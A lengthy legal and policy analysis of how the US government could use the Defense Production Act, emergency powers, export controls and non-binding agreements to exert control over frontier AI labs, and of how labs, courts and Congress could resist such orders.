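More recently, the government has used Title III to buy part of a company. In July 2025, the rare earth miner MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) reports that the stake came to 15 percent and put the Pentagon in line to become the largest shareholder. MP Materials told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the Pentagon had invested under section 303.

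It is unclear whether the deal gave the Pentagon any control over the company's management. Preferred stock does not always carry a vote, and even a 15 percent voting stake would not let one shareholder run a company if the others disagreed.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is much larger and came through a different law. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) recounts that the government acquired 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Much of the money came from grants that Intel was already due to receive under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support semiconductor manufacturing. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on its board and would vote with the board on most matters.

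The Pentagon also took 10 percent of Trilogy Metals and 40 percent of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc, and in January 2026 it committed $1 billion to the missile business of the defense contractor L3Harris. By November, the federal government had stakes in 40 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited by Klaassen. They include quantum computer makers and nuclear energy companies. The exact number is uncertain because no agency publishes an official list and counts differ (Ehsan 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). But a federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have attracted a lot of attention, so the lack of any such report is fairly good evidence that the government has no stake in either.

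### Does the DPA allow the government to buy shares?

Press argued in September 2026 that the Pentagon had never stated a legal basis for its stakes in companies and that the likely legal bases do not hold up. Eleven days later, *'This pushes the boundaries'* (Mueller, 2026) reported on a legal opinion that sets out the administration's rationale for stakes in more than half a dozen companies. The White House had helped the Pentagon explain why the deals were legal. The Pentagon therefore had a legal theory, even if it had not made it public.

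The dispute over MP Materials is about whether section 303 allows the government to buy shares in a company. The section lets the president "make provision" for purchases and other incentives but does not mention shares. The government can argue that buying stock is another way to get money to a producer. Critics can reply that Congress listed the kinds of help it wanted to allow, and that the power to purchase covers minerals or equipment, not the company that makes them. The critics seem to have the better reading. But MP Materials has little reason to sue after receiving $400 million, so a court may never decide the question.

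Unlike a lab that received a rated order, a lab offered Title III money in exchange for shares could negotiate the terms or turn the money down. If it accepted, the government might gain information or voting rights that no DPA order would give it, and those rights could last long after the emergency or the Act itself had expired.

### What limits has Congress proposed?

H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, would put several conditions on shares bought under the Act:

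- The government could not make a purchase that left it with 15 percent or more of a company's equity.
- The manager of the DPA Fund would have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms.
- Congress would receive the deal documents within 10 days, along with a certification that the investment served the Act's purposes.
- The government would have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible.

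The first condition would narrowly rule out another deal on the scale of MP Materials. The second could matter more for a frontier lab, because a lab that can raise billions from private investors would have trouble qualifying unless the government argued that those investors' terms were unreasonable.

The bill would also abolish the emergency waiver. But it would replace the rule that Congress must pass an act to approve large section 303 projects with a requirement only to give notice of projects above $100 million. Because the bill would regulate share purchases, it would make it much harder to argue that the DPA does not allow them. It would not affect the Intel stake, which did not come from the DPA.

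In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed its own safeguards in the annual defense policy bill, including an oversight board and briefings on the Pentagon's investments (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Neither proposal appears to have become law.

### What does this record mean for AI companies?

One reading is that a government this willing to use emergency laws is more likely to use them on AI companies. Trump declared the energy emergency without a sudden crisis and used it to pursue policies he had campaigned on. His administration has already turned to laws of this kind against Anthropic, and officials reportedly considered using the DPA as leverage over Nvidia.

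The administration's defeats in court support the opposite reading. Besides losing on the tariffs, it lost the first case over its orders to keep coal plants open, and a judge in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Diamond adds examples from areas where judges usually defer to a president. A judge Trump had appointed blocked his use of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding his reasons "simply untethered to facts." Five courts stopped the administration from halting construction of offshore wind farms, despite its national security claims.

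These defeats show that courts will enforce the limits of emergency laws, but the rulings often came late and did not always change what the government did. The government collected the tariffs for about a year, kept renewing its coal plant orders after losing in court, and still excludes Anthropic from defense contracts under a second law. A year under an unlawful order could do an AI lab lasting damage even if it later won in court, because the industry moves so fast.

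The second reading also relies on the administration's apparent preference for deals. MP Materials and Intel both signed agreements, and Trump's 2026 order on frontier models provides for voluntary cooperation by labs. This argument has some merit, since the government has mostly paid for the minerals it wanted when it could have tried to commandeer them. It also does not appear to have used the DPA to order a frontier lab to change or hand over a model.

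The government prefers deals but still uses emergency powers. The export order on Anthropic also ended in a deal, which the company negotiated while its two best models were switched off. On the evidence so far, the administration has used these laws on AI companies mainly to get agreements or punish refusals, and has shown little interest in running a lab itself.

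## How could a company, a court or Congress stop an order?

A lab that receives an emergency order can ask a judge to block it within days. Unless the judge agrees, the lab has to obey or risk prosecution. Its best chance is to show that the statute does not authorize the order, or that the government is punishing it for its speech. A claim for compensation may bring in money years later but rarely stops an order. Congress can let a power expire or refuse to fund its use, but it needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to end an emergency.

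### What can the lab do when the order arrives?

Suppose the Pentagon sends a lab a DPA order for a version of its model without certain safeguards, and the lab thinks the Act gives no such power.

If the lab complied, section 707 of the Act (in Title 50 of the U.S. Code) would protect it from damages. The Act has no similar protection for a company that refuses an order it honestly believes is unlawful, so a cautious general counsel would lean toward obeying.

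A lab can also avoid prosecution by complying under protest and suing, as the steel companies did in 1952. This works fairly well for compute, because the lab gets its chips back if it wins. It works badly for model weights, because even if a judge ordered the Pentagon to delete its copy, the lab could not easily check that every copy was gone.

Third, the lab could seek an injunction before the deadline. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, normally for up to 14 days, and then a preliminary injunction for the rest of the case. The lab has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that an injunction is fair to both sides and serves the public interest. Courts give national security heavy weight when they judge fairness and the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on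 the Navy's sonar training because it thought the training mattered more than possible harm to whales. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

The lab could also ask the Commerce Department for relief through the procedure for adjustments, exceptions and appeals in its regulation, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. But a company normally has to keep complying while Commerce considers its request, so the procedure is little help in an emergency.

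Finally, the lab could refuse to comply. If the government prosecuted, the lab could probably argue in its defense that the order was invalid, since the DPA does not require companies to raise that argument elsewhere first. But the government can also ask a court to order compliance, and the lab would then have to obey the court even if it expected to win on appeal. In 1946 a miners' union defied a court order during a strike at coal mines the government had seized. The Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions, holding that the union had to obey the order until a court overturned it.

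The government would also have a wide choice of courts. Section 706 of the DPA lets it bring a civil case wherever the company does business, which for a frontier lab could be almost anywhere in the country. The section also preserves cases over violations that happened before the Act expired, so a lab that refused an order in early December could still face a case after the Act expires on December 11.

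A lab could also get into trouble by accepting a rated order and then overcharging for it. Section 707 forbids giving rated orders worse terms, and FEMA's rules for its own rated orders, in the eCFR's *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, treat a willful violation of that section as a crime.

### Whom can the lab sue?

The lab would normally sue the official who carries out the order. The steel companies sued Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, rather than Truman, because courts are very reluctant to issue orders to a president.

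If an official makes the decision, the lab can try to challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency actions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. According to the U.S. Code, Section 709 of the DPA exempts DPA regulations from only part of the APA, sections 551 to 559 of Title 5, which cover how agencies make rules and decide cases. Agencies must still publish a DPA regulation, take comments for at least 30 days and answer them in writing. They can postpone these steps for a temporary regulation if an official finds that urgent and compelling circumstances make them impracticable.

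Section 709 does not mention the APA's provisions on court review, which are sections 701 to 706 of Title 5. Before 1992, it excluded all "functions exercised" under the DPA from nearly the whole APA. Congress replaced that wording with an exemption for regulations only. A court would probably now let a lab challenge a DPA order under the APA, which a lab generally can't do with an export control.

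The government would reply that the APA does not cover decisions that a statute leaves to an agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a law letting the CIA director fire anyone when he "shall deem" it necessary gave judges no standard to apply under the APA, although the employee could still raise constitutional claims. Section 101 of the DPA uses similar words. The lab would therefore do better to dispute whether "services" includes retraining a model, because courts have decided for themselves what statutes mean since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

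A lab has fewer grounds to challenge an order that the president issues himself. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to him, and the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion that a statute gives him. The lab could still argue that the statute does not grant the power, or that the order violates the Constitution. A president who expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to make the important decisions himself and have his officials only deliver them.

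### Did Congress authorize the order?

Challengers have had the most success arguing that an order exceeds the statute. They used this argument to defeat the tariffs, the TikTok bans and the first coal plant order. Against a Defense Production Act order, the argument would work best if the government demanded something new, such as a retrained model.

The government's best reply would be that Congress wrote the DPA broadly and has kept renewing it. Courts sometimes treat renewal as approval of how agencies read a law. But that argument works only if there was a settled practice for Congress to approve, and the government doesn't appear to have a settled practice of using the DPA to order companies to redesign their products.

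A lab would also invoke the major questions doctrine. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the tariff ruling confines the doctrine to powers that are both unheralded and transformative, so a high cost alone does not trigger it. On that view, the doctrine probably would not apply to a rated order for half of a lab's chips, because agencies have issued millions of rated orders, but it would apply to a nationwide cap on training under the allocation power.

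The government would then say that the doctrine is weaker in national security. Justice Kavanaugh made the fullest case for this in his dissent from the Supreme Court's tariff ruling:

1. The doctrine partly exists to stop Congress from handing its own powers to the president, but courts have long let Congress delegate more freely in foreign affairs.
2. Congress usually means to give the president flexibility there, so judges should not assume that it wanted to withhold a power it described in general terms.
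3. The Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. In 2004, it read a general authorization to use military force as allowing the detention of an American citizen, although the text did not mention detention.

Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents wide authority in many national security matters, but he said tariffs are different because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. Justice Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the president also has some constitutional power of his own.

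Gorsuch's version of the major questions doctrine would help a lab, because the Court held in the steel case that the president has no independent power to take over domestic industry. Kavanaugh's reasoning also fits a domestic order less well than it fits tariffs, which, he noted, do not apply to goods made in America. The government would answer that arming the military is plainly a matter of national security. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the doctrine's future far from settled. Since three justices in the tariff majority did not rely on the doctrine, a lab would be wise to argue first from the ordinary meaning of the statute's text.

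### Does the order violate freedom of speech?

Courts have protected some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another appeals court upheld a ban on posting code that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. Model weights would be harder to protect as speech than source code, because nobody can read them to learn a programmer's ideas.

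A lab could argue instead that its model's answers reflect choices it made in training, much as a newspaper reflects its editors' choices. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but Justice Barrett questioned whether the argument holds when a company leaves the choices to an AI system. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

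An order to retrain a model would raise a more serious problem. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she opposed. A lab could argue that retraining would force its engineers to write material teaching a model to do things they consider wrong. Apple made a comparable argument in its 2016 dispute with the FBI, but the court never ruled on it because the FBI got into the phone another way.

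The government's most useful precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). The Supreme Court upheld a law that required universities receiving federal money to give military recruiters the same access to law students as other employers, because the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech. The Pentagon would argue that it wants a working tool for its own use, and that nobody would mistake a classified system's output for the lab's opinion. This argument seems convincing against a lab that objects to new contract terms, but less so against one that objects to retraining, because the lab's staff would have to create the training material themselves.

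A court can decide a retaliation claim without deciding whether a model is speech. Anthropic won on that ground in California because the government had punished it for public criticism. The Supreme Court's decision in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) might help a lab even before the government issues an order, since it forbids officials from suppressing speech by threatening private companies. It would not help if the government's only complaint was about the contract.

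### What would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If soldiers removed a lab's servers, that would clearly be a taking. Copying its weights could be one too, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property.

An order to stop training is harder to classify as a taking that requires compensation. In 1942 the government closed gold mines it considered nonessential, hoping to free miners and equipment for the war effort. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. The government would cite this case if it limited a lab's use of its own chips. The lab would respond that the case concerned an order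 made during a world war.

**Valuing the weights.** Courts normally ask what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. That is hard to establish for a frontier model's weights, because labs rarely sell them. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train, earns $400 million a month after running costs and will be out of date in a year.

If the government takes one copy of a model for military use and the lab keeps serving its customers, the price of a similar license is probably the best guide to compensation. If such a license sells for $100 million a year, the lab would get about that much. The lab could not demand more on the grounds that the model was worth $10 billion to the Pentagon. Compensation is for what the owner lost, and the Supreme Court has refused to count extra value created by the government's own wartime demand.

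If the government takes every copy for six months, the figures are much further apart. Half of the training cost is $500 million, but six months of earnings come to $2.4 billion. If a third of the customers never return, the lab loses another $800 million over the model's remaining six months, for a total of $3.2 billion. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) would help the lab. The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha during World War II, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the customers it lost. But courts are wary of awarding future profits, so the lab might get far less than its own estimate.

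**Valuing compute.** Chips are easier to value because they have a rental market. If an order left 20,000 chips idle and each would rent for $3 an hour, the loss would be about $43 million a month. If the lab could rent the chips to someone else, it might have no loss by this measure. A delay to its next model could cost much more, but courts usually treat that as an indirect loss that the government does not have to pay for.

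A company's right to compensation can also make an order harder to stop. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that courts should not block an authorized taking for public use if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and generally cannot order the government to return a model. By the time that court ruled, the model would probably be obsolete, and the company could not erase what government engineers or a competitor's staff had learned from it.

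A lab that wants to keep control therefore has to argue that the taking is unauthorized. That argument used to put its claim for compensation at risk, because courts allowed compensation only for authorized takings. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court reduced that risk by letting landlords seek compensation for the pandemic ban on evictions, even though the Supreme Court had found that the agency that issued the ban had probably exceeded its powers.

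### Who pays for the broken contracts?

The main DPA case on this question is the Fifth Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976). Eastern had ordered nearly 100 jets for about half a billion dollars, and 90 arrived late, by an average of 80 days. McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War, because the military had asked suppliers of engines and landing gear to put its orders first. Civilian aircraft officially had the same priority rating (DO), but suppliers that resisted could expect a formal directive.

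The trial judge told the jury to excuse only delays caused by formal government orders, and the jury awarded Eastern about $24.6 million. The appeals court threw out the judgment and ordered a new trial. It held that both the DPA and the contract also excused delays caused by informal government pressure. The manufacturer still had to show that the pressure, and not its own mismanagement, had caused the delays.

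The buyer therefore bears the loss. A lab's customers would be in Eastern's position if a rated order displaced them, and they probably could not recover from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel mill's entire output, including steel that a company had a valuable contract to buy. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so the buyer got no compensation.

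Later cases suggest that a lab should get any request in writing. When families of workers who caught COVID-19 at Tyson Foods' meat plants sued, the company tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that the government had directed it to stay open under the DPA. Two appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit, found that officials had encouraged Tyson but not directed it. Those rulings were about which court should hear the cases, not about section 707, but a lab that stopped serving customers after an informal call from the Pentagon would face much the same objection.

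### How long can an unlawful order last?

| Order | Took effect | First ruling against it | End of the order | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | April 30, suspended the same day | June 2, 1952 | 55 |
| WeChat ban | Due September 20, 2020 | September 19 | Never took effect | 0 |
| IEEPA tariffs | February 4, 2025, for the first ones | May 28, suspended the next day | February 20, 2026 | 381 |

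The WeChat users got their injunction 44 days after Trump's order. Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply with the export order of June 2026, which is too little time for almost any court to act.

In the other two cases, the challengers won quickly, but higher courts left the government's orders in place during the appeals. The Supreme Court decided the steel case a month after taking it. On June 17, 2025, the toy companies in the tariff case asked the Supreme Court for an early hearing, and they waited eight months for a decision. One reason for the slower pace may be that the government can refund a tariff. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) puts the total collected by the end at more than $200 billion, which is higher than some other estimates. The government could not give a similar refund to a lab that lost control of its weights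 for 381 days.

### Could Congress stop it?

Under the original National Emergencies Act, Congress could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. After the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes like this one in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress changed the procedure in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Since then, the procedure has mostly worked when the president agreed, as when Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the border wall emergency, but Donald Trump vetoed both resolutions.

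The votes since 2025 show how far Congress is from overriding a veto. The table lists the main ones. The source for the House vote is Ya Libnan's *US House overturns Trump’s Canada tariffs in rare bipartisan rebuke* (2026).

| Date | Chamber | Emergency | Votes to end it | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2025 | Senate | Energy | 47 | 52 |
| April 2, 2025 | Senate | Drugs from Canada | 51 | 48 |
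| April 30, 2025 | Senate | Trade deficit | 49 | 49 |
| October 28, 2025 | Senate | Brazil | 52 | 48 |
| October 29, 2025 | Senate | Drugs from Canada | 50 | 46 |
| October 30, 2025 | Senate | Trade deficit | 51 | 47 |
| Early 2026 | House | Drugs from Canada | 219 | 211 |

If every senator votes, the Senate needs 67 votes to override a veto, 15 more than the Brazil resolution received. In the House, 430 members voted on the Canada resolution, so an override with the same turnout would have needed 287 votes, 68 more than the resolution received. None of these resolutions appears to have become law.

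The House voted so late because its leaders had suspended the committee's 15-day deadline for the tariff emergencies. From March 2025 to January 2026, the House used its own rules to declare that days did not count toward that deadline.

In June 2026 both chambers of Congress passed a war powers resolution on the war with Iran, the Senate by 50 to 48, and the White House said it had "no significance," according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). On September 24, the Senate rejected another resolution on the war, by 49 to 50, according to its *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026).

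Ending an emergency would not affect a rated order, because the DPA does not depend on an emergency. Congress has more control over the DPA through its expiry date. If either chamber refuses to renew the main powers, they lapse, and the president has nothing to veto. But Congress usually renews the Act together with other things it wants. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the stopgap funding law that set the December 11 date also extended a law on sharing information about cyberattacks to that day. Members who wanted to end the DPA powers might have to hold up both that law and the government's funding.

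Congress would have a better chance of changing the Defense Production Act's terms when the Act comes up for renewal. In 2014, for example, the House passed a renewal bill that restored several limits on the president's Title III powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*. Congress could also limit the president's powers over AI by stating that Title I does not cover changes to a model.

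Congress could also bar agencies from spending money on a particular kind of order. Kavanaugh pointed out in the tariff case that either chamber alone can refuse to approve funding without such a limit. He cited a 1973 law that cut off money for combat in Indochina. The president could veto the whole funding bill but would risk a government shutdown.

A funding limit from Congress would work best against orders that cost money, such as a large purchase of computing services. An order that forbids a lab to do something costs the government little more than staff time, so Congress would have to bar officials from spending work hours on it. The limit would usually need to be renewed each year, and it would not help a lab that had already handed over its model weights.

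## What would the government still not control after using all these laws?

An administration that used every available law and won most of its court cases could occupy a lab's data centers, get its own orders filled first, keep the lab's models from foreigners and perhaps obtain a copy of the weights. It still could not make the researchers stay, choose the chief executive, decide what the lab studies or own the company. Governments usually fill such gaps by agreement. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has asked labs for several commitments, none of them legally binding.

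### Staff

No federal law lets the president assign an engineer to a private AI lab. The DPA's priority power excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court used that amendment to strike down a state law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. The Taft-Hartley Act lets courts delay strikes but states that it is not illegal for an individual employee to quit (29 U.S.C. § 143).

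The military draft is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1918, so Congress could perhaps draft engineers into the armed forces and put them to work on AI. But the power to draft expired in 1973 for nearly everyone, and Congress refused to go further even in earlier crises. President Roosevelt asked Congress for compulsory civilian service in 1944 and never got it. In May 1946 President Truman asked for power to draft striking railroad workers into the Army. The House agreed the same day, but the Senate refused.

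In a declared national emergency, however, the president can call many military reservists, including those who work at AI labs, to active duty for up to two years (10 U.S.C. § 12302), and the military could then assign them to AI work. At most labs this would probably affect only a handful of people.

The government has more power to keep researchers out of a lab than to stop them from leaving. An export order can bar a foreign researcher from working on a model, but no emergency law stops an American researcher from resigning to join a competitor. California, where several frontier labs are based, does not enforce most noncompete clauses. Trade secret law would forbid the researcher to take code or weights, but the researcher could still use their skills at the new company.

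### Managers and the executive reserve

A company's shareholders elect its board, and the board normally chooses the managers. None of the emergency laws gives the president a say in either choice, including the DPA, which officials reportedly considered using as leverage over Nvidia's board. If the government seized a data center under section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, it could decide who ran it, but the chief executive would keep authority over the rest of the company.

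A 2008 law explicitly lets a federal conservator take over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (12 U.S.C. § 4617). A lab could cite that law to argue that Congress would have been just as explicit if it had meant the DPA to let officials run private companies.

Section 710(e) of the DPA, as codified, provides for a "nucleus executive reserve" whose members train to fill "executive positions in Government" during a national defense emergency. The reserve would therefore bring a lab's executives into a federal department, not send officials to run the lab. The section does not require anyone to join.

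Other parts of section 710 let the president recruit outside experts, with tight limits. Unpaid experts may normally only advise, and salaried officials must make the policy decisions. The agency must publish each unpaid expert's name and private employer. The section caps paid consultants' earnings at $50 a day, which is too little to attract many AI researchers. These provisions are due to expire on December 11, along with the Act's main powers.

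Security clearances may give the government more influence over who runs a lab. A company that does classified work must have certain senior managers cleared, and courts rarely second-guess a decision to deny clearance. The Pentagon could therefore make a lab choose between an executive and its classified contracts, but a lab that could do without the contracts could keep the executive.

### Research and ownership

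The government could use these laws more easily to stop research than to start it. An allocation order could end a training run, but a rated order needs a delivery date that the lab can meet. If the Pentagon ordered a new, more reliable training method by June, the lab could truthfully say that it can't commit to a date because nobody knows whether such a method exists.

The government could try to order research time instead of a result, because the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. That might work against a lab that already sells its engineers' time to customers. But the lab would still decide which engineers to assign, and a reluctant team could work the hours without producing much. Governments usually pay for a particular line of research through a contract, which the lab can turn down.

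No emergency law lets the government take ownership of an American lab. Section 18 lets it take only possession, and IEEPA lets it confiscate only certain foreigners' property. The DPA's requisition power did not cover a company's shares even before it lapsed. Congress formally repealed that power in 2009, according to a note in govinfo's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), the compiled text of the law. The government can buy shares, as it has in about 40 companies, but only if someone agrees to sell.

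### Agreements with antitrust protection

A company can promise things that the government could not order, such as giving it early access to a model or lending it engineers. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the US Tech Force, a program that lets nearly 30 companies place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each. Like the executive reserve, it adds to the government's staff but gives officials no authority inside a lab.

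Agreements among competitors can lead to lawsuits for restricting competition. Suppose three labs find that their newest models can break into hospital networks, and all three want to delay release until hospitals have fixed the flaws. A lab that waited alone would lose customers to the other two, but if all three agreed to wait, they could be sued.

Section 708 of the DPA gives companies a defense against such a suit if the government sponsors the agreement. The U.S. Code sets out a long procedure:

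1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds conditions that may directly threaten national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. The official consults the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gets the attorney general's approval, and issues rules for making agreements after public notice.
3. The companies negotiate at meetings that the official chairs. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript. The official can close a meeting to the public for reasons such as secrecy.
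4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.
5. The agreement lasts five years, and the government can renew it.

A lab that used this defense would have to prove it acted within the agreement. It would lose the defense if the government had not "actively supervised" the agreement, or if the lab's purpose was to break the antitrust laws. The attorney general can also end an agreement at any time, and anything the companies do afterwards is not protected.

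Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies. The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the Defense Department in a military emergency. In August 2020, FEMA set up one for making and distributing medical supplies, as part of the pandemic response that the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) examines. Because section 708 is permanent, the government could sponsor an AI agreement even if other parts of the Act lapsed. But it could not force a lab to join, and a lab that stayed out could release its own model while the others waited.

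### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

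The 30 days come before the lab releases the model to "other trusted partners," whom the government helps choose, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the shorter period to pressure from industry and David Sacks, the former White House adviser.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. That limit applies only to the order, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license for two of its models.

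The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Labs do take part in the reviews. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department manages them and has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

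### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

- controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
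- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord says Congress or regulators might eventually write these measures into law. For now it creates no regulatory duty, and Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

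The accord could still have some legal effect through other laws. Scott Kupor, an administration official, and others told Curi that outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. A company that told investors it had these controls when it did not could face a fraud claim. But such a claim would protect investors from false statements, and a company could avoid it by admitting it had dropped a control.

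The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Signing a document with the president does not protect those meetings from antitrust law, and the government does not appear to have used the section 708 procedure for them. Agreeing on testing standards would carry little antitrust risk, but agreeing to delay models would carry more.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 but gave it no stated powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael is a vice chair. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around February 12, 2027.

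At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility."

A task force cannot fine a lab for not sharing information, because Congress has not given it that power. But its members and their colleagues can use the powers of their own offices. The Pentagon can withhold contracts, and Commerce could demand much of the same information under section 705 of the DPA while that section is in force.

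| Arrangement | What it asks of a lab | Does it bind the lab? | Does it bind the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 agreement | Cooperate with competitors under federal supervision | Not unless the lab joins; it must then follow the terms to keep the antitrust defense | Yes, officials must follow the procedure |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days' early access | No | It directs agencies, but nobody can sue to enforce it |
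| September 2026 accord | Four layers of control | No, though false claims about the controls could break other laws | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Prompt reports of incidents | No | Only its own deadline, which the president could presumably change |

### Does all this amount to control?

Some writers want the government to go much further and own the labs. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants it to take the AI companies without paying their owners, and argues that the Defense Production Act "can be the lever of victory." But the Act no longer allows requisition. Ackerman also rejects the example of France, which paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Even if Congress passed a new law to nationalize the labs, the Fifth Amendment would require the United States to pay for them, as France did.

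Other writers think the old laws fit AI badly. Grabow objects that presidents have stretched the DPA by expanding the meaning of national defense, and Mehra and Baker have raised related objections. These writers have the stronger argument on retraining a model or taking its weights. The wording of section 18 also supports them, since Congress gave steel producers their own subsection and never mentioned computing. Their argument is much weaker for chips and hosted services.

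*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must take responsibility for the security of frontier labs rather than leave it to the companies. Existing laws would support parts of this policy, including inspections under section 705 and security conditions on export licenses and classified contracts. But none of these laws imposes a general duty on labs to protect their weights or to let the government screen all their employees. A president who wanted every lab to meet one security standard would need the labs' agreement or a new law.

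The best-supported view is that the government already controls the labs without owning them. Conner calls the unpublished framework part of a "de facto" licensing system. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Yet Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) criticizes the same order in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* for not being mandatory. Both can be right, because the order does not legally bind the labs, but the government can use other laws against a lab that refuses to cooperate.

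The government exercises this kind of control under the Export Control Reform Act. In June, Commerce used it to take two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026) responded in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* by calling for something between inaction and a shutdown. A lab might win a challenge to such an order, but if it is losing customers every day, it has good reason to settle first, as Anthropic did.

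Export licensing covers who may use a model, and it works best on a lab that wants to sell one. If a lab used its most capable model only for internal research by American staff, the Commerce Department would have no export to license.
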